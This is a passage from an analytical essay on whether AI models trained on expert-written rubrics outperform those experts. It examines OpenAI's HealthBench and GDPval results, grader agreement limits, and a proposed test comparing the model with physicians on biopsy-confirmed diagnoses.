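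These results are weaker evidence that the model knows more medicine than its teachers. OpenAI designed the comparison, tested its own model and has not published the results for outside review. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, for *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, that OpenAI relies on a network of about 260 physicians, many of whom worked on HealthBench. If the panel came from the same network, its members may share the views of good medical writing that shaped the model. These tests are also hard to run correctly. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had to revise that model's HealthBench scores in September because of a misconfiguration.

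### GDPval's comparisons with professionals

GDPval covers many more professions, and its main measure doesn't depend on rubrics. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a set of accounts. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled results.

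In the first results, from autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI then reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. HIT Consultant (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 beat the human baseline in every medical role on the test. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained another 6.2% on a second version of the test while producing 22% fewer tokens. The versions may differ, so that gain can't simply be added to the earlier figures.

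Scores this high may be near the limit of what the test can measure. Two professionals agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time. If each picks the better result with probability p and makes mistakes independently of the other, they agree with this probability:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives a p of about 0.82. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of comparisons. The estimate is rough because OpenAI's figures include ties and some disagreements reflect taste. But it means that a model scoring 83% could be slightly better than a typical professional or far better. To address this, Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human baseline with the work of increasingly strong models.

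Using a model as the judge makes comparisons cheaper but not more certain. *GDPval*'s automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value models produce for the energy they use, Google's Gemini judged the results with a rubric that the model doing the work never saw. It agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%, so the result suggests, but doesn't establish, that Gemini is as good as a human grader.

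Much of the early gap between models and professionals came from unreliability. Most of the models in the first comparison lost mainly because they didn't fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Telling GPT-5 to check its work more carefully raised its win rate by five points and increased the share of cases in which it inspected the files it produced from 15% to 97%. It could already make a presentation but often didn't look at the result. Criteria about completeness and presentation are easy to write, so rubric training should be effective against errors like these.

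How much rubric training contributed to the gains on GDPval is unknown outside the laboratories. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says only that the training data include information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", along with public text, licensed material and users' data. Laboratories also changed the pretraining, the amount of reasoning, the tools and the size of reinforcement learning runs between the models compared on GDPval. The people who write a laboratory's rubrics are probably not the experts whose work served as the GDPval baseline, so a high score doesn't show that a model has surpassed the experts who wrote its rubrics.

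The test also leaves out work in which professionals are likely to have their greatest advantage. It excludes tasks that require a lot of tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The prompt supplies the full context, whereas in real jobs finding out what needs doing is often a large part of the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models less context, their performance fell.

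### Testing the authors against their model

A laboratory could test whether a model surpasses the experts who wrote its rubrics by giving both the same problems. Medical diagnosis would be a good place to start, because the correct answer sometimes becomes known later. The laboratory could collect 300 old cases in which a biopsy or an operation eventually settled the diagnosis, and show the physicians and the model only what was known at the first visit. The cases would have to be unpublished, so that the model could not have read about them in training.

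The test would compare answers to each case from four sources: a rubric author working alone, a team of authors who can consult one another, the model before rubric training, and the same model afterwards. If the trained model beat the lone authors but not the team, it would have become more reliable than the individual authors or pooled some of their knowledge. Comparing the model before and after rubric training would show how much of its advantage came from the rubrics and how much from pretraining.

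The best evidence of discovery comes from the cases where the trained model and the team disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60 of the 300 cases, and only one of them is right each time. If the model is right in 40 of these, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time if the two were equally good. The laboratory could then check whether the rubrics would have given those 40 correct answers low scores. If so, the model would have been right in ways that its training did not reward, and the rubrics would be holding it back.

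Treatments are harder to test than diagnoses because each patient receives only one of the treatments being compared. Detecting a fall in the rate of treatment errors from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 patients in each group. Studies in working clinics can enroll that many. HIT Consultant cites a live study with Penda Health, a primary-care provider, in which an assistant based on OpenAI's models reduced errors in both diagnosis and treatment. The study tested clinicians using the assistant, so it measured how much a model can help a clinician, not whether the model is better than the physicians who wrote its criteria.

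Where outcomes are missing or take too long, a more senior panel could judge the work without seeing the rubrics or knowing who produced each answer. Three graders per comparison would be a sensible minimum. If each is right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 91% of the time. If each grader spends an hour on each comparison, 300 tasks with three pairings each would take 2,700 hours and cost about $300,000 at Mercor's average rate.

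Such a panel can show that a model has become more reliable than the rubric writers or has pooled their knowledge, but it shares the profession's blind spots. In 1983, a panel of eminent gastroenterologists would have preferred the acid-reducing drug. The problem is harder to get around in law, because a court rules only on the brief that somebody filed, so the model's alternative never gets a ruling, even if it was better.
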